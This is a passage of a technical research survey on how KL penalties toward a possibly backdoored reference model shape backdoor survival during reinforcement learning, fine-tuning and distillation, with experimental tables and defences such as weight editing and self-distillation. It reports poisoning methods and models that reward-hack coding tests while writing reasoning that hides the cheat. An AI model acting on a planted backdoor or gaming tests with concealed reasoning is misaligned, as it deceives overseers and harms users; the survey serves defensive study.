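*Kerkoporta* comes closest to a direct test, because its reinforcement learning used no KL penalty (β = 0). The researchers had planted a backdoor in two coding models with SFT, which also made the models worse at coding. They then ran GRPO on 100 to 200 coding tasks to repair the damage. They left out the penalty because the reference would have been the damaged checkpoint, and the penalty would have pulled the models back toward it.

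| Model | GRPO steps | Attack success rate | Average reward on terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0 | 94.8% | 24.1% |
| 4B | 6 | 95.5% | 27.4% |
| 4B | 12 | 96.2% | 35.6% |
| 9B | 0 | 84.1% | 35.8% |
| 9B | 12 | 82.2% | 34.9% |
| 9B | 22 | 83.8% | 36.5% |

The 4B model's score on terminal tasks rose by almost half, so training clearly changed the model. Yet the backdoor stayed as reliable as before, even though no penalty was pulling the policy toward the reference. The runs lasted only 12 or 22 steps, however, so this result may not hold over several hundred.

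The lack of a training signal about triggered behaviour can't fully explain the persistence. The clean SFT data of Zhan and colleagues lacked that signal too, yet SFT still cut attack success from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning seems to disturb unrelated behaviour less than SFT does.

### Small weight updates

One possible reason is that reinforcement learning changes the weights less. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, for example, it used a much lower learning rate and far fewer updates. A model whose weights hardly change will keep nearly all of its behaviour, including a backdoor.

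Beyond that extreme case, the size of a weight change is a poor guide to what a model loses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) examines forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. The researchers trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. They then compared several measures of change by how much of the variation in forgetting each explained (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

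| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from the trained model to the starting one (the penalty's order) | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Total absolute weight change | 0.34 |

Some runs changed the weights a lot and forgot little, while others did the opposite. The Fisher-weighted result also suggests that a full training run may move the weights too far for the approximation KL ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ to be accurate.

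Shenfeld and colleagues also examined an earlier claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a model's weights. In their runs, this pattern came from using bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds very small updates to zero. When they repeated the training with a more precise format, the pattern disappeared and performance was identical.

### Closeness without a penalty

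The other possible source of the persistence is on-policy learning itself. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. GRPO left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, whereas SFT lowered them substantially. GRPO also reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

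GRPO differs from SFT in two main ways: the model learns from its own responses, and it learns from failures as well as successes. To find out which mattered, the researchers tested two more methods on the science questions. One reinforced only the model's own correct responses and behaved like GRPO, while the other used both correct and incorrect responses from outside sources and behaved like SFT. The policy therefore stayed close because the model learned from its own responses.

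The mathematics behind this is simple when the reward is 0 or 1. Suppose a model writes many responses to a prompt and the developer discards the wrong ones. The remaining distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the model's original distribution of any that contains only correct responses. Reinforcement learning does something similar in small steps. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, it converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, even when β is zero.

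The formula for the optimal policy doesn't cover a β of exactly zero. The theorem covers that case under ideal conditions, where the developer gets the policy that the formula approaches as β shrinks toward zero. For the fruit-naming assistant, that policy still used fruit names in 98.7% of triggered files, so dropping the penalty wouldn't remove the habit even if such files appeared in training.

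Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. For example, the theorem requires that if a network can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. A real training run may therefore still narrow to a single way of answering, with or without the backdoor.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of the penalty by running GRPO with the penalty coefficient β at 0.05 and at zero. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8B parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic game. The models learned and forgot similar amounts at both settings, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The tests for forgetting included two safety datasets, so they covered some dispositions as well as abilities.

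SFT caused much more forgetting than GRPO. When the 8B Llama model learned the arithmetic game through SFT on a larger model's answers, its accuracy on the game rose by 25.5 points, but its average accuracy on other tasks fell by 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy on the game by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training responses at the start of each pass through the data.

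Chen and colleagues dispute part of the account in *RL's Razor* because, in their runs, the KL divergence from the starting model didn't always track forgetting. But they agree that learning from the model's own responses preserves old behaviour, even without an explicit penalty.

Neither group tested a backdoor, and a planted behaviour might be more fragile than the abilities that benchmarks measure. But their findings fit both the backdoor's survival in *Kerkoporta* at β = 0 and the losses that Zhan and colleagues saw during SFT, which trained on a fixed set of recorded solutions. When the trigger is absent from training, on-policy learning and the lack of a training signal are probably enough to explain most of a backdoor's survival.

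### When a weak penalty makes a difference

The penalty has a clearer effect on behaviour that appears throughout training but that the reward doesn't score. The UK AI Security Institute found an example in the reasoning that models write before they answer.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), trained models on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. In the main experiments, the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. The problems were hard, so cheating was the easiest way to earn the reward. The researchers set β to 0, 0.005 or 0.02 for four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and also tried 0.1 on a 32B Olmo model. The models learned to cheat at most of these values, and did so sooner when β was lower.

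A follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom, *Preliminary investigation* (June 2026), compared a β of 0.02 with no penalty on Olmo-3-32b, using three random seeds. The model learned to cheat either way. Without the penalty, it usually described the cheat in its reasoning, but with the penalty it more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly, then submitted code that cheated. Qwen-2.5-32b often did this even without the penalty, and almost every time with it.

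The penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the total loss, but its influence was large because the reward depended on the code and not on the reasoning. Passing the tests earned 4 points. In the formula for the optimal policy, a reward gap of 4 at a β of 0.02 multiplies the odds of cheating by e²⁰⁰, which overwhelms any realistic preference in the reference model. (The algorithm rescales rewards within each group of responses, so the exact number doesn't apply to the actual training.) But if the model can find the cheat without reasoning about it, honest-sounding reasoning gets the same reward as reasoning that describes the cheat. With no reward gap, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's style of reasoning at any positive β.

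Two further tests support this account. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the final code, the mismatch between reasoning and code fell by roughly half, so the penalty on the reasoning isn't the only cause. When they kept the full penalty but subtracted 0.5 points for mismatched reasoning, the reasoning became faithful. In the formula, a gap of 0.5 at the same β shifts the odds by a factor of about 70 billion, so even a small reward for the right behaviour should outweigh the penalty.

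The reference's style of reasoning was harmless, but the same pull can preserve a harmful tendency. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in a setting simple enough to compute the training gradients exactly. Under some conditions, training made the policy cheat less than its base model did. Raising β to 0.3 returned the policy to the base model's mix of honest and cheating successes, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

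A hidden disposition that shows up on ordinary prompts and doesn't affect the reward would be in the same position as the reasoning in the institute's runs. The developer might see the policy improve at its task under a very weak penalty and assume that it had moved away from the reference in other ways too. The comparison doesn't apply to a backdoor whose trigger never appears in training.

### When the reward opposes the penalty

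Experiments with a clean reference show how easily a reward can overcome the same pull toward the reference. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied decentralised GRPO, in which several participants share the responses they write and train their own models on the shared pool. In one experiment, a malicious participant supplied a quarter of the responses, which were correct solutions to mathematics problems with an irrelevant phrase added. Without a KL penalty, the honest participants' models learned within about 40 rounds to write the phrase almost every time.

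The researchers repeated the experiment with β set to 0.01 and 0.1. They describe the penalty's protection against the attack as minimal, and it also slowed ordinary learning when there was no attack. The reference model almost never wrote the phrase, so in this case the penalty discouraged the planted behaviour but failed to stop it.

A rough calculation shows why. GRPO weights each response by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the 3 poisoned responses in a group of 12 are correct and the other 9 are wrong, as might happen early in training. Each poisoned response then gets a weight of about 1.7. In the token-level formula for the pull, the bracket π_ref/π − 1 can't fall below −1, so the pull away from any token in the phrase has a weight of at most β. The push toward the phrase is therefore at least 17 times as strong as the pull when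 β is 0.1, and at least 170 times when β is 0.01.

The poisoned responses also came from outside the honest models, so those models lost the protection of on-policy learning. Training reinforced a phrase they would almost never have written themselves. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this result, because it assumes that the policy learns from its own responses.

On-policy training can also overcome a penalty, as long as the policy sometimes produces the rewarded behaviour. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B learned to contact an outside server at a β of 0.04. The average GRPO weight on responses that used the server peaked at about 0.9, which by the same calculation is more than 20 times the penalty's largest possible pull on a token that training has made more likely.

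If the reward doesn't depend on the reference model's backdoor, even a small β can help preserve it over a long training run. These results therefore don't imply that a small β is harmless.

### Which recipes still use a penalty

How often this matters in practice depends on what developers use, and published recipes vary. Lambert gives several examples in *Lecture 10*.

| Recipe | KL penalty toward a reference |
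|---|---|
| open-instruct, an open training library | β = 0.05, applied in the loss |
| A public GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B | β = 0 |
| TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a terminal | β = 0 in the final version |
| GLM-5 | Removed to speed up learning |
| Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 | No penalty and no reference model |

TMax tested a small KL penalty before dropping it. The penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward. Lambert attributes the wider move away from the penalty to the demands of long tasks with tools, where the more urgent problem is a mismatch between the policy being trained and the version that generates its responses. Newer methods therefore limit that mismatch instead.

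In their June follow-up, Golechha and colleagues instead list Kimi with DeepSeek among the open developers whose training includes a KL penalty or an equivalent term for each token. Lambert separately describes a limit in Kimi's training on the ratio between the policy and the version that generates its responses. The accounts may conflict because they differ on whether that kind of term counts as a penalty. Golechha and colleagues note that the training details of the leading closed models aren't public, so nobody outside those companies can say whether those models are trained with a KL penalty.

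Setting β to zero removes the penalty's pull toward the backdoor but leaves the other causes of persistence. A later stage of on-policy distillation would bring that pull back at full strength if the teacher had the backdoor.

### The missing experiment

Two literature searches found no study that varies β with a backdoored reference and measures attack success, although one may exist. Comparing the existing studies can't isolate the effect of β, because they also differ in their models, backdoors, rewards and length of training.

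A suitable experiment would start every run from the same backdoored model and vary β (0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3) and trigger exposure (0%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%). Each combination would be run with the backdoored model as the reference and again with a clean version of the same model as a control. The choice of reference makes no difference at β = 0, so those runs would not need repeating, which leaves 36 conditions, or 108 runs with three seeds each. A small model would keep this affordable, since *Kerkoporta* trained its 4B model on four A100 GPUs.

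The backdoor should work about 90% of the time at the start, so that the policy writes enough safe responses to learn from. If the clean reference misbehaves on 0.1% of triggered prompts, and a safe response to a triggered prompt earns 0.1 more reward than misbehaviour, the formula for the optimal policy predicts the following misbehaviour rates for any exposure above zero.

| β | Misbehaviour with the backdoored reference | Misbehaviour with the clean reference |
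|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | below 0.001% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 0.04% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 0.07% |

These predictions assume that the algorithm doesn't rescale rewards by their spread within each group. *Kerkoporta* used a version of GRPO without that step. Real runs may also stop well short of the optimum, so the researchers should record the probability of the backdoored response throughout training as well as the final attack success rate.

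A second set of runs should give both responses the same reward. The formula then predicts a rate of 90% with the backdoored reference and 0.1% with the clean one, at every positive β. The run at β = 0 would show how well on-policy learning preserves the backdoor without the penalty. If its rate also stayed near 90%, the penalty would add little. If its rate fell while the rate in the runs with a backdoored reference held steady, the difference would measure the penalty's contribution.

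In runs with zero exposure, any effect of β has to come through shared weights. Repeating those runs at several learning rates would test whether the backdoor survives only because the updates are small. Adding SFT runs that reach the same task performance would test whether it survives because the policy learns from its own responses. The researchers could also start from a copy in which other training has already weakened the backdoor and see whether the penalty restores it.

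## Changing or correcting the reference

A KL penalty toward a clean model can stop a policy from picking up unwanted behaviour from its training data. If the reference itself is flawed, a developer can weaken the penalty, use another reference, or repair the existing one. Each option could also weaken the policy's good safety behaviour, which may come from the same flawed model.

### Penalties toward a clean model

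In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a penalty can block subliminal learning. They told teacher models to love a particular animal, had them write number sequences or worked solutions to math problems, and removed any text that mentioned the animal. They then trained student models on the remaining text with SFT. Each student started from the same model as its teacher, and some were trained with a penalty for diverging from that starting model.

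The method, called liminal training, keeps the penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then lowers it steadily to zero. The penalty is the KL divergence from the original model to the student, the reverse of the usual order, computed on the teacher's text.

On the mathematics data, plain SFT raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.32 percentage points across five models. Liminal training cut that increase to 0.85 points, and accuracy on mathematics problems still rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 for plain SFT. Gemma 4B was no less accurate than with plain SFT, but Llama 8B was 7.3 points less accurate.

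The timing of the penalty mattered. In one experiment, a 1.5B-parameter student model learned from mathematics solutions written in French, and the researchers tested whether it then answered English questions in French. The trait was visible in the training data, so the student could learn it by imitation.

| Penalty | Answers in French, averaged over training | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
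| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full in the first pass, then falling to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Full throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Before training, the student's mathematics accuracy was 29.3%, and the classifier labelled 5.5% of its answers as French. An early penalty therefore blocked nearly all of the French and kept most of the gain in mathematics. The late penalty probably blocked French better than its average suggests, because the average includes two passes without a penalty. It more clearly reduced the gain in mathematics, where accuracy ended 17 points below that of plain SFT.

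Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment this way but could not do so reliably, so their results cover only preferences and style. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did transmit it in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They gave a 7B Qwen teacher a malicious system prompt and trained a student on the number sequences it wrote. They varied the weight of a KL penalty toward the original model, and that model gave no misaligned answers in their test.

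| Penalty weight | Misaligned responses | Accuracy on the number task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

The strongest penalty removed most of the misalignment but lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. A general KL penalty penalizes every change in the student's answers, including the changes the task requires.

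Liu and colleagues also tested a narrower penalty. Before training, they measured how a malicious system prompt shifts the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers. During training, they penalised the student only when its probabilities moved too far in that direction. Misaligned responses fell to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy, though the rate varied considerably between runs. The developer has to specify the trait in advance, so this method can't protect against a disposition that nobody has thought of.

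Nor does a penalty toward a clean model always work, as Kitkana and Arora found with their small digit-recognition networks.

### The same pull with a flawed reference

These penalties helped because the reference was clean and the data was tainted. A short calculation shows what happens when the two are swapped.

Take SFT with a KL penalty of weight λ, running from the reference to the student as in liminal training. Suppose the student chooses between two responses, one of which is bad. The bad response makes up a share d of the training data, and the reference gives it with probability p. The student's probability q that minimises the total loss is

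q = ( d + λp ) / ( 1 + λ )

This is a weighted average of the data and the reference. With a clean reference (p = 0) and data that is bad 90% of the time, raising λ from 1 to 5 lowers the student's rate of misbehavior from 45% to 15%. With clean data and a reference that misbehaves 90% of the time, the same change raises the rate from 45% to 75%. Yanagisawa and colleagues soften both models' probabilities before comparing them, so the formula doesn't describe their runs exactly.

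Liu and colleagues' narrower penalty has the same limitation. It keeps the trait near its level in the original model, so if that model were already malicious, the developer would have to choose a different target level.

A company that fine-tunes another firm's model may have good reason to distrust its data, the model, or both, and it usually can't tell which case it is in. The KL penalty protects it from bad data but can preserve backdoors and hidden dispositions in the model.

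### A weaker penalty

The simplest remedy is to lower β or set it to zero, which requires no knowledge of the flaw. It works only if something else in training opposes the flaw. Otherwise, the optimal policy keeps the flaw at any positive β. The backdoor in *Kerkoporta* survived even without a KL penalty.

Task performance is also a poor guide to how far to lower β. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried constant penalties with weights from 10 to 0.0001. As they weakened the penalty, mathematics accuracy recovered first and began to level off while the unwanted trait was still partly suppressed. If the same pattern holds with a flawed reference, a developer who lowers β until the task score stops improving may still leave it high enough to preserve some of the flaw.

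A weaker penalty also protects good behaviour less. Suppose the reference refuses a certain kind of harmful request 99% of the time, and a reward model that scores helpfulness gives compliance 0.05 more reward than refusal. The formula for the optimal policy then gives a refusal rate of about 98% at β = 0.1, 40% at β = 0.01 and almost zero at β = 0.001. If β is low enough for a small reward to remove a backdoor, a small error in the reward can also remove refusals.

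Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that training a policy on its own responses gives it some protection against forgetting, even without a KL penalty. This also protects the backdoor from being forgotten.

### Updating the reference

A developer can instead keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* notes that some developers already do this, using the tuned model from one stage as the reference for the next.

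Each replacement resets the pull to zero and accepts every change so far. If every round reaches its optimum under the same reward, the policy after k rounds is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( k · r(x, y) / β )

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The exponent shows that k rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. Suppose the first reference misbehaves on 99% of triggered prompts, the safe response earns 0.2 more reward than the misbehaving one, and β is 0.1. The misbehaviour rate is 93% after one round, 64% after two, 20% after three and 0.45% after five. If both responses earn the same reward, the rate stays at 99% however many rounds the developer runs.

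The advantage over a small β is that each round makes only a limited change, so the developer can test the policy before adopting it as the next reference. The developer does not need to know about the flaw, but must judge that the new policy is better than the old reference, and the tests behind that judgement can miss a hidden flaw. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, for example, reinforcement learning made a rare planted behaviour common. If a developer adopted that policy as the next reference, the penalty would then preserve the behaviour it had previously opposed.

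An updated reference is also less likely to revive a backdoor that other training has suppressed, because it doesn't pull the policy back toward its earlier style.

Good behaviour can erode in the same way as bad behaviour. If compliance earns 0.05 more reward than refusal and β is 0.1, the refusal rate in the earlier example falls to about 89% after five rounds and 40% after ten. The drop in any single round doesn't look alarming, so the developer should compare each policy with the first reference as well as the latest one.

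### A different or second reference

A developer who has a clean model can use it as the reference while still starting training from the suspect model. The penalty pulls the policy away from the backdoor whenever the trigger appears in training. If the trigger never appears, the penalty could still correct a broad disposition, much as aligned teachers restored misaligned students, but it would probably leave a narrow backdoor in place.

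The developer has to know that the replacement is clean. One candidate is the model the supplier started from, if it is public. Using it avoids flaws from the supplier's fine-tuning but not flaws from pretraining, which tests of a pretrained model can miss.

A replacement may also lack good behaviours that the original had. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* examines this problem in small distilled models, which developers often use as references because they need less compute. Distillation tends to preserve common behaviours and drop rare ones. When the reference almost never produces a desirable response, the policy seldom samples that response during training, and the KL penalty is large when it does. In experiments with the SmolLM2 small language models, training with a distilled reference led to lower reward than training a fuller model first and distilling it afterwards.

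The same difficulty applies to safety. If a replacement reference refuses a certain kind of harmful request only once in 10,000 attempts, raising the refusal rate to 99% at β = 0.1 requires a reward gap of about 1.4 in favour of refusing. If the original reference already refuses 99% of the time, keeping that rate requires no reward gap.

Another possibility is to keep the original reference and add a clean one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives the optimal policy when the penalty is a weighted sum of the KL divergences from several references. For two references with weights α and 1 − α,

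π*(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^α · π₂(y|x)^(1−α) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The two references combine as a weighted geometric mean. For a choice between two responses, the resulting log odds are the weighted average of the references' log odds plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the original reference misbehaves on 99% of triggered prompts, the clean one misbehaves on 0.1%, and the reward does not depend on this behaviour.

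| Weight on the clean reference | Misbehaviour on triggered prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

Equal weights bring the rate well below 50% because the clean model's log odds are further from zero than the original's. Unlike a smaller positive β or an updated reference, this remedy works even without help from the reward. However, the result is purely theoretical and covers only prompts that appear in training. Training also requires running every response through an extra model.

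The average also weakens safety behaviour. If the original refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and the second model, which has had little safety training, refuses it 10% of the time, equal weights give a refusal rate of 77%. Ideally, the second model would lack the flaw but be as safe as the original.

### Editing the weights

The developer can also repair the suspect model before using it as the policy or the reference. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents a way to do this without further training, but the method requires the developer to already know the trigger and how it appears in prompts.

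The NEEDLE method averages the model's internal activations on about 100 prompts with and without the trigger. At each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with the backdoor. The method then edits the weights from the middle layers onward so that they no longer add anything along that direction.

The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that control refusal, so deleting it can also weaken the model's safety. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate four refusal directions from responses to harmful requests and choose an edit that leaves those directions unchanged. After editing each layer, they correct any remaining drift in refusal before moving to the next.

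The experiments used two 4B models, each with six planted backdoors. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a fake secret key into code. The table compares NEEDLE with four defences based on fine-tuning. CROW penalises abrupt changes in activations between layers, and BD-VAX uses deliberately backdoored copies to find suspicious parts of the model.

| Defence | Needs the trigger | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Change in harmful responses, Gemma | Change in harmful responses, Qwen |
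|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | +4.0 points | −3.7 points |
| SFT on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | +1.4 points | −2.4 points |
| SFT with the trigger added to clean examples | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | +6.0 points | +3.4 points |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | +19.8 points | +3.6 points |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | +6.5 points | +1.4 points |

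The comparison partly reflects the information each method uses, since three of the four alternatives work without the trigger. The fairest comparison is to SFT with the trigger added, which still left attack success near 30% on average, with large differences between backdoors.

NEEDLE also changed ordinary behaviour least. On clean prompts, the edited models' average KL divergence per token from the backdoored model was 0.03 nats for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for the other methods. An edited model used as the reference can therefore still keep the policy close to most of what the original did well.

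Protecting refusal limits how much safety the model loses. For one of the insult backdoors in Gemma, removing the backdoor direction alone raised harmful responses by 14.0 points, while the full method, which also protects refusal, raised them by 5.8. The method was least effective against backdoors that made a model refuse ordinary requests, leaving attack success as high as 15.5% in Qwen. The unwanted behaviour in these backdoors is itself refusal, so protecting refusal also protects part of the backdoor.

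A developer who removes a backdoor from a model should also use the repaired model as the reference. Otherwise, the KL penalty would pull the policy back toward the old reference's backdoored behavior whenever the trigger appeared in training. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether later fine-tuning can bring a removed backdoor back.

### Using the model's own clean answers

A backdoored model usually answers well when the trigger is absent. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use those answers as the target for prompts that contain the trigger. The models in their study start with a fully masked answer and fill in many positions at once, unlike ordinary language models.

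Once the developer has identified the trigger, the method makes two copies of the poisoned model. One stays fixed as the teacher and sees only clean prompts. The other is the student, which sees each prompt both with and without the trigger. Training minimises

loss = KL( T(clean) ‖ S(triggered) ) + KL( T(clean) ‖ S(clean) )

T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the answer. The first term trains the student to respond to a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and the second preserves its behaviour on clean prompts. In the fruit-naming example, the teacher would be given a file without the "harvest build" comment, and its sensible variable names would be the student's target for the same file with the comment.

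Wang and colleagues ran this on 40 backdoored models, using 600 training steps and 512 prompts without reference answers. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, and the average quality score on clean prompts went from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5. In the worst case, quality fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

The KL term here trains the model to match a poisoned teacher, yet it removes the backdoor because the teacher is never given inputs that contain the trigger. The method therefore needs no separate clean model.

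A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't use the first term. Only the second term remains, and it is zero from the start because the student begins as a copy of the teacher, so training changes nothing and the backdoor stays intact. Guessing the wrong trigger is little better, since it teaches the student to ignore a harmless word.

Safety behaviour on clean prompts should survive, because the teacher also behaves safely on those prompts. Some of the backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, and the attack success rate for these backdoors fell from 87% and 89% to 4% and 5%, even though the training prompts were everyday instructions. But the researchers didn't separately measure refusals on clean harmful requests. The method also preserves any hidden disposition that doesn't depend on the trigger, such as flattery, because the teacher shows it on clean prompts too.

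The 1% figure may not carry over to ordinary language models. The method matches the model's first prediction for all positions in the answer, whereas an ordinary model would have to match the teacher token by token as the answer grows.

### Damping the teacher's unusual differences

Fu and colleagues propose defending on-policy distillation by suppressing large differences between the teacher's probabilities on triggered and clean prompts. The defence doesn't require knowing the exact trigger, but it assumes that the trigger is an uncommon word with a suitable synonym.

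For each training prompt, the defence finds uncommon words and uses a language model to replace them without changing the meaning. The student answers the original prompt, and the teacher computes its token probabilities for that answer, first with the original prompt and then with the rewritten one. If the two sets of probabilities for a token differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from the set for the rewritten prompt. Otherwise, it learns from the set for the original prompt.

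The defence measures the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence from each distribution to their midpoint. The researchers set the threshold at 0.0025 nats. When the choice is nearly even between two tokens, the distributions exceed this threshold if they differ by about seven percentage points, so an ordinary change of wording can also trigger the defence.

With 3B models and 2% trigger exposure, the defence cut attack success from 89.2% to 15.0%. The threshold controls how much ability the student loses in exchange:

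| Threshold | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate | Instruction following | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 8.3% | 73.1% | 61.7% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 9.2% | 78.1% | 64.3% |

At a threshold of zero, the student learns almost entirely from the teacher's probabilities for the rewritten prompts. This gives the best protection, but the student scores more than 15 points lower on instruction following than it does at a threshold of 0.0025.

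Four existing defences left attack success between 30.8% and 55.0%. They also made the students less safe on prompts without the trigger. On harmful requests without the trigger, students gave harmful answers 15.8% of the time with no defence, 31.7% after fine-tuning on clean data, and 5.0% with the new defence. In this test, the new defence suppressed the backdoor without reducing refusals.

The defence could weaken refusals in other cases. If the uncommon word in a request is a poison's name, a careless replacement could make the request look harmless, and the student would then learn from the teacher to answer it. Fu and colleagues check that each rewritten prompt keeps its meaning, so the protection depends partly on how well that check works.

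Some triggers would also survive the rewriting. Any female name sets off the backdoor of Dubiński and colleagues, so replacing one female name with another would not affect it. A disposition without a trigger would also survive, because the teacher would show it on both versions of the prompt.

A developer could apply the same comparison to a KL penalty in reinforcement learning by computing the reference's probabilities on both versions of each prompt. Fu and colleagues tested the comparison only in distillation, where no reward competes with the pull toward the reference.

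## Judging a reference model of unknown origin

Most of those remedies require a known trigger or a clean model. A developer who downloads another company's weights usually has neither, and must use indirect evidence to decide how far to trust the model.

### Building on other companies' models

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is in this position with its model Composer 2. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi account confirmed this in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) and added that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership. This is not evidence that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor.

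Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, then gave it a short phase of SFT and a long phase of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The reinforcement learning included a KL penalty, but the report doesn't specify β or the reference model. If Cursor followed the usual practice, the reference was the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started, Kimi K2.5 after the continued pretraining and SFT.

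Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 over two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, after testing three abilities: answering questions about software libraries, reconstructing a file after many edits, and predicting Cursor's private code. Kimi K2.5 scored highest on the first test (83.2%, against 79.2% and 68.9%), while DeepSeek V3.2 did better on the other two. Cursor also considered how efficiently its systems ran each model. These criteria are sensible for a coding model, but a backdoored model that behaved normally without its trigger could do just as well on them.

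Many other companies use models they did not train. In November 2026, two US House committees reported that American businesses widely use open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from Chinese developers. The committees found much of this use hard to track and warned that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that their case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner Anysphere. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

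Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, citing geopolitical risk, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. The technical problem doesn't depend on the supplier's country, however. Zhan and colleagues also mention WebRL, a project that used SFT and reinforcement learning to turn Meta's Llama models into web-browsing agents.

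### How little poison a backdoor may need

A supplier can release a backdoored model without knowing it. Much pretraining text comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish or edit pages and may need to control very few of them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs, they used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

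The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the 13B model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The pretraining studies described earlier poisoned 0.1% of the data, about 600 times that proportion.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

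Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that a backdoor for a more harmful behaviour did survive it, but with the larger share of poisoned data. It is therefore still unknown whether 250 documents could plant a lasting backdoor in a commercial agent.

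Later clean training weakened the backdoors at very different speeds. In a 6.9B model from the open Pythia family, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining. Fine-tuning had a larger effect on an 8B Llama model that had learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, bringing its attack success rate close to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

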